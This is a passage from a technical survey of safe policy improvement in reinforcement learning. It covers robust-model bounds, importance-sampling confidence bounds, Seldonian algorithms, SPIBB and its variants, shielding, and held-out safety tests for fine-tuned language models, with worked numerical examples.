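Petrik and colleagues also analyse a bound that takes less computation. It subtracts γR·e(s, a)/(1 − γ) from each reward, where R is the largest absolute reward, and then evaluates the policy in the estimated model. The penalty assumes at every step that an unexpected transition could lead to the worst possible return. In the three-state example with e = 0.1, it subtracts 9 per step, and the bound for (a, c) falls from 85.5 to 0.

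### Comparing two policies in the same model

To avoid the excessive strictness of the usual acceptance test, Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement within one shared model:

max over π of min over P in Ξ of [ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P)].

In their example of an optimal policy that the usual test rejects, this comparison gives an improvement of 11 − 10 = 1 in the good model and −9 − (−10) = 1 in the bad one, so the guaranteed improvement is 1. The baseline's improvement over itself is 0, so the maximum guaranteed improvement is never negative, and the chosen policy is safe whenever Ξ contains the true model.

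The same thing happens in the three-state example. With e = 0.2 and (b, c) as the baseline, the usual test compares 81 with 82.9 and keeps the baseline, although (a, c) returns at least 5 more than the baseline in every model in Ξ.

The best policy under this criterion may have to be randomised. In another of their examples, the set contains two models, and the baseline returns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One alternative returns 3 and 1, so it gains 1 only in the first model. Another returns 2 in both, so it gains 1 only in the second. No deterministic policy guarantees a gain in both models, but choosing between the two alternatives by a fair coin toss gains ½ on average in either model.

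Petrik and colleagues prove that the loss of the chosen policy is at most the smaller of two numbers. One is the baseline's own loss. The other is

(2γR/(1 − γ)²) · (d_π*·e_π* + d_π_B·e_π_B),

where e_π lists the error limits of the actions that π takes. Only errors in states that the optimal policy or the baseline visits count, which is an advantage over simply solving the estimated model, whose loss bound uses the largest error anywhere. The number itself is seldom informative. With γ = 0.9, R = 10 and e = 0.1 it is 360, and no policy in the three-state example can lose more than 80. They also prove the identical bound for the usual test, so the case for the shared-model criterion rests on examples and experiments.

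Computing the criterion is NP-hard even when the new policy is fixed. Finding the worst model for a single policy is easy when the set is rectangular, because each state can be handled separately. But here the same transitions affect both the new policy and the baseline, so a change that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's too.

### Treating the baseline's transitions as known

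Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that sets the error limit to zero for every action the baseline takes and leaves the other limits unchanged. The baseline's return is then the same in every remaining model, so maximising the improvement reduces to maximising the worst-case return, which takes polynomial time. The resulting policy follows the baseline where the alternatives are uncertain and departs from it where the model is accurate.

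They prove that this solves the original problem if the baseline's transitions are known exactly. Otherwise the reduced set may exclude the true model, and the output may be unsafe. Suppose an owner chooses once between two actions, each with a return of 1 or 0. The baseline action returns 1 with probability 0.6, but this probability is estimated at 0.5. The other action returns 1 with probability 0.57, and the lower bound calculated from its records is 0.55. Every estimate is within its original error limit, yet the approximation gives a guaranteed gain of 0.05 for switching to the other action, when switching actually lowers the owner's expected return by 0.03.

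A weaker guarantee survives. Take the true model and replace only the transitions of the baseline's actions by their estimates. The result belongs to the reduced set, so the new policy is at least as good as the baseline there. If e_B is the largest original error limit on the baseline's actions, the replacement changes either return by at most γR·e_B/(1 − γ)², so the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

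2γR·e_B/(1 − γ)².

In the three-state example this is 1,800·e_B. A tolerance of 1.8 requires an e_B of 0.001, which takes about 14 million records of each baseline action. Petrik and colleagues instead justify the approximation on the practical grounds that the baseline has often generated the data and that errors in its transitions often affect both policies alike.

The approximation was tested on a grid of 12 by 3 states that models customers moving through a website. The columns stand for stages of the visit and the rows for the customer's satisfaction. The baseline was the best policy that ignores satisfaction. Over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline and did much better than the usual robust test when samples were few. Solving the estimated model without any allowance for error sometimes gave a policy much worse than the baseline. The approximation did well even though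 the samples came from a uniformly random policy rather than from the baseline.

The other test used a battery for buying and selling electricity. The physics of the battery is well understood, so only the transitions between 10 price levels were uncertain. The baseline came from a simplified model with 3 price levels. Averaged over 5 runs, the approximation gave the best results in most cases. The results of both experiments are average improvements, so they don't show how often a single run fell below the baseline, and 5 runs could easily miss a rare failure.

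### Merging states

Merging similar states reduces S and with it the number of records needed, but it adds uncertainty because the outcome of an action now depends on which state in the group the process is in. Ordinary aggregation assigns fixed weights to the states in a group. The method of Petrik and Subramanian also takes the worst case over all weights within a distance ω of the assumed ones. The result is a lower bound on the return if, in each group, the shares of time that the policy spends in the states are within ω of the assumed weights. Setting ω = 2 allows all weights, so the bound always holds.

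Under (a, d), all the time spent in the group of s0 and s2 is spent in s0. With all the assumed weight on s0, the bound is 90 for ω = 0 and 89.1 for ω = 0.2. For ω = 2 it is 10, the same as DRADP's bound with the constant and the indicator of s1. Petrik and Subramanian describe their method as a special case of DRADP with rectangular sets. It runs in polynomial time, whereas DRADP is NP-hard. The uncertainty set here covers the error from merging states but not sampling error, which they leave to later work.

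### Smaller uncertainty sets

Some of the pessimism comes from loose confidence bounds. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes a method that computes an exact binomial confidence interval for each transition probability. Suppose the owner in the three-state example has 100 records of each pair, and all records of a pair show the same next state. At 95% confidence overall, the intervals give that next state a probability of at least 0.936, compared with 0.815 from the formula with 2^S. This raises the lower bound for (a, c) from 73.3 to 84.3, which is above the baseline (b, c)'s best case of 82.6, so the owner can switch after 100 records of each pair instead of 530.

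Other ways of shrinking the set give up validity. In its experiments, *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) made the standard sets less cautious by treating any transition absent from the data as impossible. But a disaster with a 1% chance is absent from 100 records 37% of the time. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, also exclude unobserved transitions when centred on the observed frequencies, because the divergence is infinite for any model that allows such a transition.

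The size of the set can also be a design choice unrelated to confidence. In *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) use it to allow for differences between a simulator and the real system. They prove that the number of simulator samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case return is nearly the best possible grows only linearly with the number of states. But the worst-case return is a lower bound on the real return only if the real system lies within the chosen distance of the simulator, and simulator samples cannot establish that.

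### Bayesian sets

Petrik and Russell start from a prior distribution over models and update it with the data to get a posterior. For each state-action pair, they draw 1,000 models from the posterior and find the smallest set around the average model that contains all but a fraction δ/(S·A) of them. This set can be much smaller than the standard one if the prior is informative.

Their main argument is that a set need not contain the true model at all. The return estimate is safe if the computed value function v is a subsolution for the true model, which requires only that

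min over p of p·v ≤ p*·v

for the pairs that the policy uses, where p* is the true distribution over next states. A confidence region ensures this inequality for every conceivable v at once. Much of its size serves value functions that never arise. If the owner knew in advance how the states rank by value, for instance, the 2^S in the formula would drop to S, and the error limit for 36 states with 100 records of each pair would fall from 0.81 to 0.48.

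Their algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), uses this freedom. It builds the smallest sets that satisfy the inequality for a short list of value functions, solves the robust problem, and adds the resulting value function to the list. It repeats these steps until the sets also satisfy the inequality for the newest value function. The loop may never end, in which case the algorithm can use the larger Bayesian sets instead. Choosing v after seeing the data does not invalidate the guarantee, because the probability is over the unknown model with the data held fixed, though this reasoning depends on the prior.

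In a test with a single transition to five states of known value, all estimates were supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. Over 200 simulated datasets, the standard and the simpler Bayesian sets never failed, a sign that they were too cautious, while RSVF failed about 5% of the time and gave tighter bounds. RSVF also gave the tightest bounds on two complete decision problems, swimming against a current and controlling a growing population, but none of the robust methods failed on these, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. In the single-transition tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true model from the prior, so those results do not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

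### Percentile criteria

With a posterior over models, the owner could use the percentile criterion, which asks directly for the return that a policy exceeds in, say, 95% of the posterior. An uncertainty set with 95% probability gives a lower bound on this return, but the bound is often loose. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a process that moves once, to one of three end states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior gives these states average probabilities of about 48%, 48% and 5%. At 80% confidence, the return under the worst model in the Bayesian set is 0.025. They report a percentile return of 0.17, while an exact calculation gives 0.15, which is six times the bound from the set.

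Finding the policy with the best percentile return is NP-hard, so Lobo and colleagues apply the percentile one step at a time. For each state and action, they compute the chosen percentile of r + γp·v across the posterior. They then update v in each state to the value of the best action, and repeat until v converges. This needs no explicit uncertainty set. If the permitted failure probability is δ/(S·A) for each state-action pair, the final v is a subsolution for the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, by the same argument as for RSVF. They prove that the resulting bound is tighter than the one from Bayesian sets. For large samples, Bayesian sets grow with the number of states, while the size of the sets implicit in their method does not depend on it.

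The one-step percentiles still do not add up to the percentile of the whole return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) explains why no adjustment will fix this. It considers all criteria that depend only on the probability distribution of a policy's return across models and that never prefer a return that is lower in every model. If the true model is unknown but fixed, this kind of state-by-state recursion can compute only two of these criteria exactly, the worst case and the best case.

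Even the average return does not satisfy the recursion. In one example, a process receives a reward of 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With γ = ½, its average return is 2·log 2, or about 1.39, but putting that value into the recursion and averaging over one step gives 1.35. The recursion treats the continuation probability as if it were drawn afresh at each step, but a process that has continued for a while probably has a high one.

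The result does not rule out algorithms that keep track of more than the current state, or that improve the policy directly by gradient steps. Benyamine and colleagues caution that the best policy for such criteria may have to depend on the history, which makes it harder to use in practice.

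## Lower bounds from reweighted trajectories

Robust models, DRADP and the methods based on value functions all assume that the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows. Hospital records may violate this assumption, because two patients with identical charts can differ in unrecorded ways. Importance sampling does not need this assumption. It gives more weight to trajectories (complete records of single runs) that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

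### How reweighting works

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the process's probability of the next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Dividing the trajectory's probability under the new policy π by its probability under the baseline π_B therefore cancels everything else and leaves the weight

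w = [π(a_0|s_0)/π_B(a_0|s_0)] · [π(a_1|s_1)/π_B(a_1|s_1)] · …,

with one factor per step. Let G be the discounted sum of rewards in the trajectory. Averaged over the baseline's trajectories, w·G equals ρ(π), because multiplying by w replaces each trajectory's old probability with its new one. Nobody needs to know the transition probabilities.

The randomised baseline in the three-state example chooses a in s0 with probability 0.1 and returns 82.8. To evaluate (a, c), the owner weights trajectories that begin with a by 1/0.1 = 10 and all others by 0. Every trajectory that begins with a returns 90, so w·G is 900 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Its average is 90, the true return of (a, c), but its standard deviation is 270.

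A single unlikely action causes that spread, and the factors multiply over longer trajectories. If the new policy doubles the probability of each action taken, the trajectory's weight is 2^10 = 1,024 after 10 steps and 2^20, about a million, after 20. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always takes the first. Out of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps, about ten agree with the new policy throughout. With 20 steps, there is about a 1% chance that at least one does, and if none does, the estimate is 0.

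In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) use this single-state example to show how wasteful the method can be. A moderate number of records is enough to learn about two actions in one state, but importance sampling ignores states and treats each sequence of actions as a separate case. For trajectories of T steps, their error bound grows with the square root of C^T, where C is the largest ratio at any one step. The bound stays small only for policies close to the baseline. For example, if no ratio exceeds 1.05, the weight is at most 2.7 after 20 steps.

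If the new policy takes actions that the baseline never takes, the estimate leaves out the returns of trajectories that cannot appear in the data. As with the clipped occupancies of Huang and colleagues, the estimate is then too low on average provided that no return is negative, so the guarantee relies on rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1. If the baseline is the deterministic policy (b, c), every weight for (a, c) is 0, so the bound is also 0, which is valid but uninformative.

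### From an average to a lower bound

To get a lower bound from n independent trajectories, the owner has to subtract an allowance for sampling error from the average of w·G. Concentration inequalities supply one by limiting how far an average can stray from its expected value. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the largest possible value b of w·G. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ (average of w·G) − b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

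For (a, c), b is 900. Even if the average is exactly 90, it takes about 23,400 trajectories to certify with 95% confidence that (a, c) beats the baseline's 82.8.

With longer trajectories, b becomes extremely large. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) recorded 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps on a simplified version of Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest weighted return observed was about 316, while the largest possible was over a billion.

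Their remedy is to replace every weighted return above a cap c by c itself. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound for the capped values is also a lower bound on the return. Let Y be the smaller of w·G and c, and let σ_Y be the standard deviation of Y in the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ (average of Y) − σ_Y·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

A low cap c discards real returns, while a high one inflates the last term of the inequality. The inequality holds for a cap fixed in advance, so c is chosen using one twentieth of the trajectories and the bound is computed from the rest. For the car, the best cap was around 100.

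| Inequality | What the allowance depends on | 95% lower bound for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | The observed values | 0.055 |
| Capped version | Cap and sample variance | 0.154 |

They also tested the method on advertising, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but 2 million trajectories would be a lot of data for a hospital.

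*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) adds two less cautious tests. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed and, in large samples at 95% confidence, subtracts 1.645 standard errors from it. For (a, c), this reduces the number of trajectories required from 23,400 to about 3,800. The bootstrap resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times and takes a low percentile of the resulting averages, with a correction for skewness.

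| Test | Assumption about the average | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Capped concentration inequality | None | Exact for any number of trajectories |
| t-test | It is normally distributed | Approximate |
| Bootstrap | Resampling reproduces its variation | Approximate |

To compare the three methods, Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds for the mean of a skewed distribution, using 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 repetitions. The concentration inequality never failed. The t-test's failure rate started below 5% and approached 5% as the number of samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5%. They chose a gamma distribution to imitate weighted returns, but its upper tail is much thinner than that of the car's weighted returns, where the largest observation was over 1,600 times the average. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how the bootstrap performs when trajectories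 are long.

### One search, one test

The owner sets a required return, normally that of the baseline, and an accepted risk δ for the procedure that finds a new policy.

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each policy considered, use the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. The mean and variance come from the training set and the sample size from the test set.
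3. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the required return, choose the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, choose the policy with the highest predicted bound.
4. Compute the chosen policy's lower bound from the test set. If it reaches the required return, output the policy. Otherwise output "no solution found", and the owner keeps the baseline.

Predicting the bound steers the search away from policies that look excellent but would fail the test because their weights vary too much. The search can still overfit small training sets, so Thomas and colleagues also offer a version that considers only mixtures of a new policy and the baseline, with proportions set by cross-validation. The guarantee depends only on step 4, so it holds even if the search and the prediction are unreliable.

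### Why the test data can be used only once

As with the bounds from sampled transitions, testing several policies on the same data raises the risk of a false acceptance. Letting the test data influence the policy search is worse, because the weighted returns then become biased estimates of the resulting policy's return.

Suppose trajectories last 10 steps, the baseline picks one of two actions by a coin toss at every step, and the return is 1 or 0 with equal probability regardless of the actions. Each of the 1,024 fixed sequences of actions is then a policy with an expected return of ½. Among 10,000 trajectories, about ten follow any given sequence, and about five of those succeed. But an owner who searches all the sequences will typically find one with 13 successes. Its estimated return is 13 × 1,024/10,000 = 1.33, above the maximum possible return of 1, and the t-test on the same data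 gives a "95% lower bound" of 0.72. Such a search almost always produces a false bound. On 10,000 fresh trajectories, the same policy typically gets an estimate near 0.5 and a lower bound near 0.13.

The bound from the concentration inequality would still have held despite this misuse, because its allowance is so large that the bound is negative for every cap. Thomas and colleagues rely on this slack in Daedalus2, an incremental algorithm that deploys each accepted policy, collects more trajectories and searches again. It reuses old test data in later tests, although those data have already influenced which policies it considered and deployed. They expect the resulting error to be much smaller than the slack in the inequality. That is plausible but unproved, so even with the concentration inequality, Daedalus2 has an exact guarantee only until its first change of policy.

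The original Daedalus discards the test data whenever it accepts a policy, which makes each round's guarantee valid, but the risks still add up over rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the probability of at least one bad acceptance in k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

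### The experiments of 2015

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on a 4 by 4 grid, on the car, and on an advertising simulator based on another company's data, always with δ = 0.05. They set the required return to an estimate of the initial policy's return, so the guarantee was relative to that estimate.

On the car, they ran the single-search version 100 times for each amount of data. With 50 trajectories, the concentration inequality never led to a new policy. With 900 it produced improvements, and with cross-validation, 400 were enough. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three led to an optimal policy.

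Daedalus2 did better with the same amount of data. After 200 trajectories on the car, its policies scored between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the two approximate tests, compared with about 0.6 for the single search. Each improved policy visits better parts of the problem, and its trajectories give tighter bounds for even better policies. With the bootstrap, Daedalus2 could certify improvements from as few as 50 trajectories.

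There were no false acceptances on the grid or in advertising, and on the car the rate was below 0.6% for every test, far below the permitted 5%. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from 10 runs, and a method that failed in 5% of runs would have a 60% chance of no failures in 10 runs. The car and grid results come from 100 runs each and suggest that reusing the test data did little harm in these problems.

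### What the owner must know instead

Bounds from trajectory weights rely on assumptions about the records instead of the assumptions about the problem that bounds from occupancies and value functions need. No function class has to contain the true value function or density ratio. The process may also depend on unobserved variables, as long as the recorded policies chose their actions from recorded information. But the start distribution, rewards and dynamics must stay the same between recording and deployment. This condition may fail in advertising, where Thomas and colleagues note that firms often retrain their policies daily because users change.

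The owner must also know the probability that the baseline would choose each recorded action. A retailer's software can log these probabilities, but doctors do not write down how likely they were to choose another treatment. Estimating the probabilities afterwards makes the guarantee approximate, and small errors compound. If every estimate is 5% too low, each weight after 20 steps is 2.8 times too large, and so is the estimated return.

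The trajectories also have to be independent, unlike the records used in Feng and colleagues' intervals, and each counts as a single observation however long it is. Reweighting is the more trustworthy choice for a short treatment programme with logged probabilities and thousands of patients. It is close to useless for a warehouse that has run for years without interruption, because all of its data form one trajectory.

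### Seldonian algorithms

The held-out test does not depend on what the owner wants to guarantee. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised it to any measure g of undesirable behaviour that the user can estimate from data. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if its output satisfies

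Pr( g(output) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Setting g to ρ(π_B) − ρ(π) gives safe policy improvement. An algorithm is quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is normally distributed.

Their main example in reinforcement learning is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before meals, and g measures how much a new policy increases the prevalence of low blood sugar. Each trajectory covers one day, which keeps the products of ratios short. In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never adopted a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm also used importance sampling but took the policy with the highest estimate. Because of the optimiser's curse, it often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though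 its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the framework to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and describes two earlier extensions. Satija and colleagues (2021) guarantee that a new policy is at least as good as the baseline on each of several objectives, and Chandak and colleagues (2020) allow the process to change over time.

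### Safety tests for language models

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the word fragments it produces one at a time. Reweighting an old model's responses to evaluate a new model quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. If the new model gives each token 1.05 times the probability the old model gave it, a 200-token response gets a weight of about 17,000. But developers can usually run the new model on test prompts before releasing it. The weights are then all 1, and developers only need to do the held-out test.

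Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use the test this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a developer trains a reward model on the comparisons to predict which responses people will prefer, then fine-tunes the language model towards those responses. Chittepu and colleagues train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. During fine-tuning, they require the average cost plus a safety margin to stay below a threshold. They then sample responses to held-out prompts, compute an upper bound on the average cost with a t-test, and release the model only if the bound is below the threshold.

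With δ = 0.1 and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, they observed no failures in 30 trials. A method that failed 10% of the time would do this well only 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials show that the cautious fine-tuning worked but don't show whether the test can catch a harmful model. In another experiment, they reserved 4,000 prompts for the test and tried each of five thresholds once on a model of 3 billion parameters. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a held-out test, missed the two strictest.

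The guarantee concerns the cost model's average score, which can differ from actual harm, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because the cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every cost would not change how well the model fits these comparisons, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Comparing the new model's average cost with the old model's on the same prompts would cancel the constant and turn the test into one of safe improvement.

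*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses a set of human preferences to improve an initial policy. The probability that it returns a policy worse than the initial one under the unobserved true reward is at most δ. The experiments use simulated robots rather than language models.

Averages can hide rare but serious failures, so *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) certifies a floor such that at most about a tenth of a model's scores fall below it. The paper compares 24 combinations of models, instructions and settings, and a fixed jury of five language models scores the responses from 0 to 100. It uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each combination and 2,500 fresh prompts to test the floors. It can test every floor on the same prompts because the combinations and floors are fixed beforehand and the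 method corrects for their number. The most convincing result must pass at a risk of δ/24, the next at δ/23, and so on until one fails.

In 500 trials, the selected candidate's floor was valid 96.4% of the time, above the promised 95%, and the method selected no candidate in 2.4% of trials. The correction raised the certified floor by 1.5 points compared with using δ/24 for every candidate. Shihab and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers the jury's scores, not human safety.

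Human ratings of a model's responses cost more than the responses themselves. In *OTROPE* (September 2026), Xiang, Zhang and Cai reuse people's ratings of an old model's responses to evaluate a new model. They match old and new responses by meaning, rather than computing probability ratios, and use the ratings to correct an automatic evaluator. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if either the matching or the evaluator also converges to the truth. This guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited data, so an acceptance test would still need an allowance for finite-sample error.

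## Limiting how far the new policy departs from the old one

A policy that chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as the baseline has nearly the same return. Restricting the search to policies close to the baseline therefore gives some protection against a drop in return. Offline methods of this kind keep the new policy close to the baseline where data is scarce. Methods that can collect new data change the policy in many small steps and take new measurements after each one.

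### Keeping the baseline where records are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, follows the baseline for every action with too few records. It needs few enough states to list, and has three steps:

1. Count the records N(s, a) of each state-action pair and estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
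2. Wherever N(s, a) is below a threshold N_min, fix the probability of that action at the baseline's value, π_B(a|s).
3. In each state, give the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. Evaluate the new policy in the estimated model, and repeat this step until the policy stops changing.

The resulting policy has the highest return in the estimated model among all policies that agree with the baseline on the rare pairs. Finding it takes about as much computation as solving the estimated model without restrictions.

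The randomised baseline in the three-state example chooses action a with probability 0.1 and returns 82.8. In 100 runs, about 10 begin with action a. With a threshold of 7, SPIBB can move all the probability to action a and reach a return of 90. With a threshold of 20, action a has to keep its probability of 0.1, so the new policy is the same as the old one. SPIBB also keeps a rare action's probability unchanged when every recorded use of it ended in disaster, and it never uses an action that the baseline never takes.

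Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, restate SPIBB's guarantee. Write ρ̂ for a return in the estimated model, V_max for the largest absolute value a state can have, and S and A for the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) − ρ(π_B) ≥ ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_B) − (4V_max/(1 − γ))·√((2/N_min)·log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)).

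The estimated gain, ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_B), is never negative, because the baseline is one of the candidates. The last term is an allowance for errors in the model. If it exceeds the estimated gain, the excess is the tolerance ζ. Setting the allowance equal to ζ and solving for the threshold gives

N_min = (32·V_max²/(ζ²·(1 − γ)²))·log(2·S·A·2^S/δ).

### How large the threshold would have to be

One of Galesloot and colleagues' test problems is Frozen Lake, a slippery grid of 64 cells with four actions, where they use γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 3. For 95% confidence and a tolerance of one tenth of V_max, the formula requires 69 million records of each pair. With the threshold of 3, the allowance is 478 times V_max. Two returns can differ by at most twice V_max, so the guarantee is true but doesn't rule out any possible loss.

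Wienhöft and colleagues tightened the threshold in 2023. They rewrote the problem so that every action has at most two possible outcomes, which removes the factor 2^S. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the new logarithm as log(8·S²·A²/δ). (The paper's printed formula has ζ where it should have ζ², because the threshold would otherwise depend on the units of reward.) A further version of the threshold replaces the general inequality for sampling error with quantiles of a beta distribution.

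| Source of the threshold on Frozen Lake | Records of each pair |
|---|---|
| Original guarantee | 69 million |
| Two outcomes per action | 21 million |
| Two outcomes per action, with beta quantiles | 16 million |
| Experiments | 3 |

Other experiments use higher thresholds, up to 1,000, which are still thousands of times too low. Researchers usually choose the threshold by trial and error and compute the tolerance afterwards.

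In the three-state example, suppose the owner wants to certify the gain of 7.2 from replacing the randomised baseline with (a, c), knows that the baseline returns 82.8, and has estimates that happen to be exactly right. SPIBB's original guarantee requires 4.7 million records of action a, or about 47 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality applied to reweighted trajectories requires 23,400 runs. A robust model with the usual error limits requires about 540 records of each pair that (a, c) uses, which takes 5,400 runs. SPIBB requires so many because its allowance for error assumes that every error could reduce the return by the largest possible value at every step, whereas the robust calculation uses the values that actually occur in the process.

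SPIBB is therefore better understood as a cautious way to choose a policy than as a way to certify one. An owner can still test the chosen policy separately before accepting it.

### Softer limits and unknown baselines

A hard threshold treats 19 records like none and 20 like a million. Soft-SPIBB, by Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), gives each state a budget ε instead:

Σ_a e(s, a)·|π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)| ≤ ε,

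where e(s, a) is the error limit on the transitions of that pair. Changes to well-recorded actions use up little of the budget. In the example with 100 runs, 10 records of a give an error limit of 1.23 and 90 records of b give 0.41, so moving a probability p from b to a costs 1.64p. A budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 0.3, and the return rises to 85.2. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 would have changed nothing.

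Simão and colleagues describe Soft-SPIBB's original bound as looser than SPIBB's and dependent on extra assumptions. For a fixed V_max, its tolerance grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), whereas SPIBB's grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Scholl and colleagues (2022) later found problems in the theory of Soft-SPIBB and proposed corrected versions, so the original bound should not be relied on.

Nadjahi and colleagues compared SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB with other methods on randomly generated problems, baselines and datasets. The two were the most reliable, and they tied for the highest average return with a method that lowers the reward of rarely recorded state-action pairs. On a task with continuous states, they beat that method and a standard deep Q-learning method in both reliability and average return.

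Both algorithms need the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital usually doesn't have. Simão and colleagues estimate them by the observed frequencies N(s, a)/N(s), where N(s) counts the visits to s, and use equal probabilities in states without records. With n independent trajectories and rewards of at most R in absolute value, this adds

(2R/(1 − γ))·√((3·S·A + 4·log(1/δ′))/(2n))

to the tolerance and 2δ′ to the risk of failure. In the three-state example with two actions per state, 10,000 trajectories and δ′ = 0.025, the extra tolerance is 8. SPIBB's own allowance at a threshold of 1,000 is 492, so not knowing the baseline is the smaller problem. One step of the proof treats the estimated baseline and the records as independent, on the grounds that their dependence can only bring them closer together. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

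### Sharing records between similar situations

When a problem has known structure, the same record can count for several state-action pairs. On Frozen Lake, for example, the same slip probability applies across the grid. Engelen and colleagues assume that the owner knows which transitions share a probability, but not its value. Their version of SPIBB pools the records of all state-action pairs that have the same pattern of outcomes. Ten records from each of 50 cells then count as 500, so more pairs pass the threshold.

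Before looking at any data, they also remove actions that cannot be optimal. This requires only the rewards and a list of possible transitions. They compute each state's value twice, once as if an opponent picked every outcome and once as if a helper did. If an action's value with the helper is below the state's value with the opponent, no transition probabilities could make that action optimal. In one of their examples, an action leads only to states worth at most −191 and −195, while another choice guarantees at least 0.

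They tested both ideas on five problems, with 1,024 simulated datasets for each setting and a threshold of 200. Pooling matched the performance of ordinary SPIBB with less than a hundredth of the data on a grid world and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions helped on two problems, by up to a factor of 100. On the taxi problem, where both ideas applied, combining them worked best. Using a general-purpose logic solver to find removable actions more exactly was too slow to be practical. One solver took six hours to show that a single action could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

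The paper says that the pooled version is guaranteed to do at least as well as SPIBB, but its results contradict this for individual datasets. On three problems the new policy was sometimes worse than the baseline, and the declines were larger with pooling because one wrong estimate affects many states. Raising the threshold to 1,000 on rock-paper-scissors reduced the declines. All the declines stayed within the permitted tolerance, but that tolerance was about 41 in a game of 20 rounds and about 2,895 on the taxi problem, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

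### Shielding the baseline

SPIBB falls back on the baseline, so it inherits the baseline's dangerous actions. Galesloot and colleagues remove these with a shield. The owner specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method then estimates an interval for every transition probability. From these intervals, it computes each action's worst-case probability of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. It forbids actions for which this probability is too low, usually 80% or less, and divides the probability the baseline gave them equally among the permitted actions. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline.

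The experiments included 1,000 runs of each method on each of four problems, which had 26 to about 118,000 states. SPIBB used thresholds of 3 to 7. With small datasets, shielding generally raised both the average return and the average of the ten worst runs. On the largest problem, a simplified Pac-Man, the average return of the ten worst runs with a shield was higher than the average of all runs without one, at every dataset size. Shielding also helped a second method, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's estimated value.

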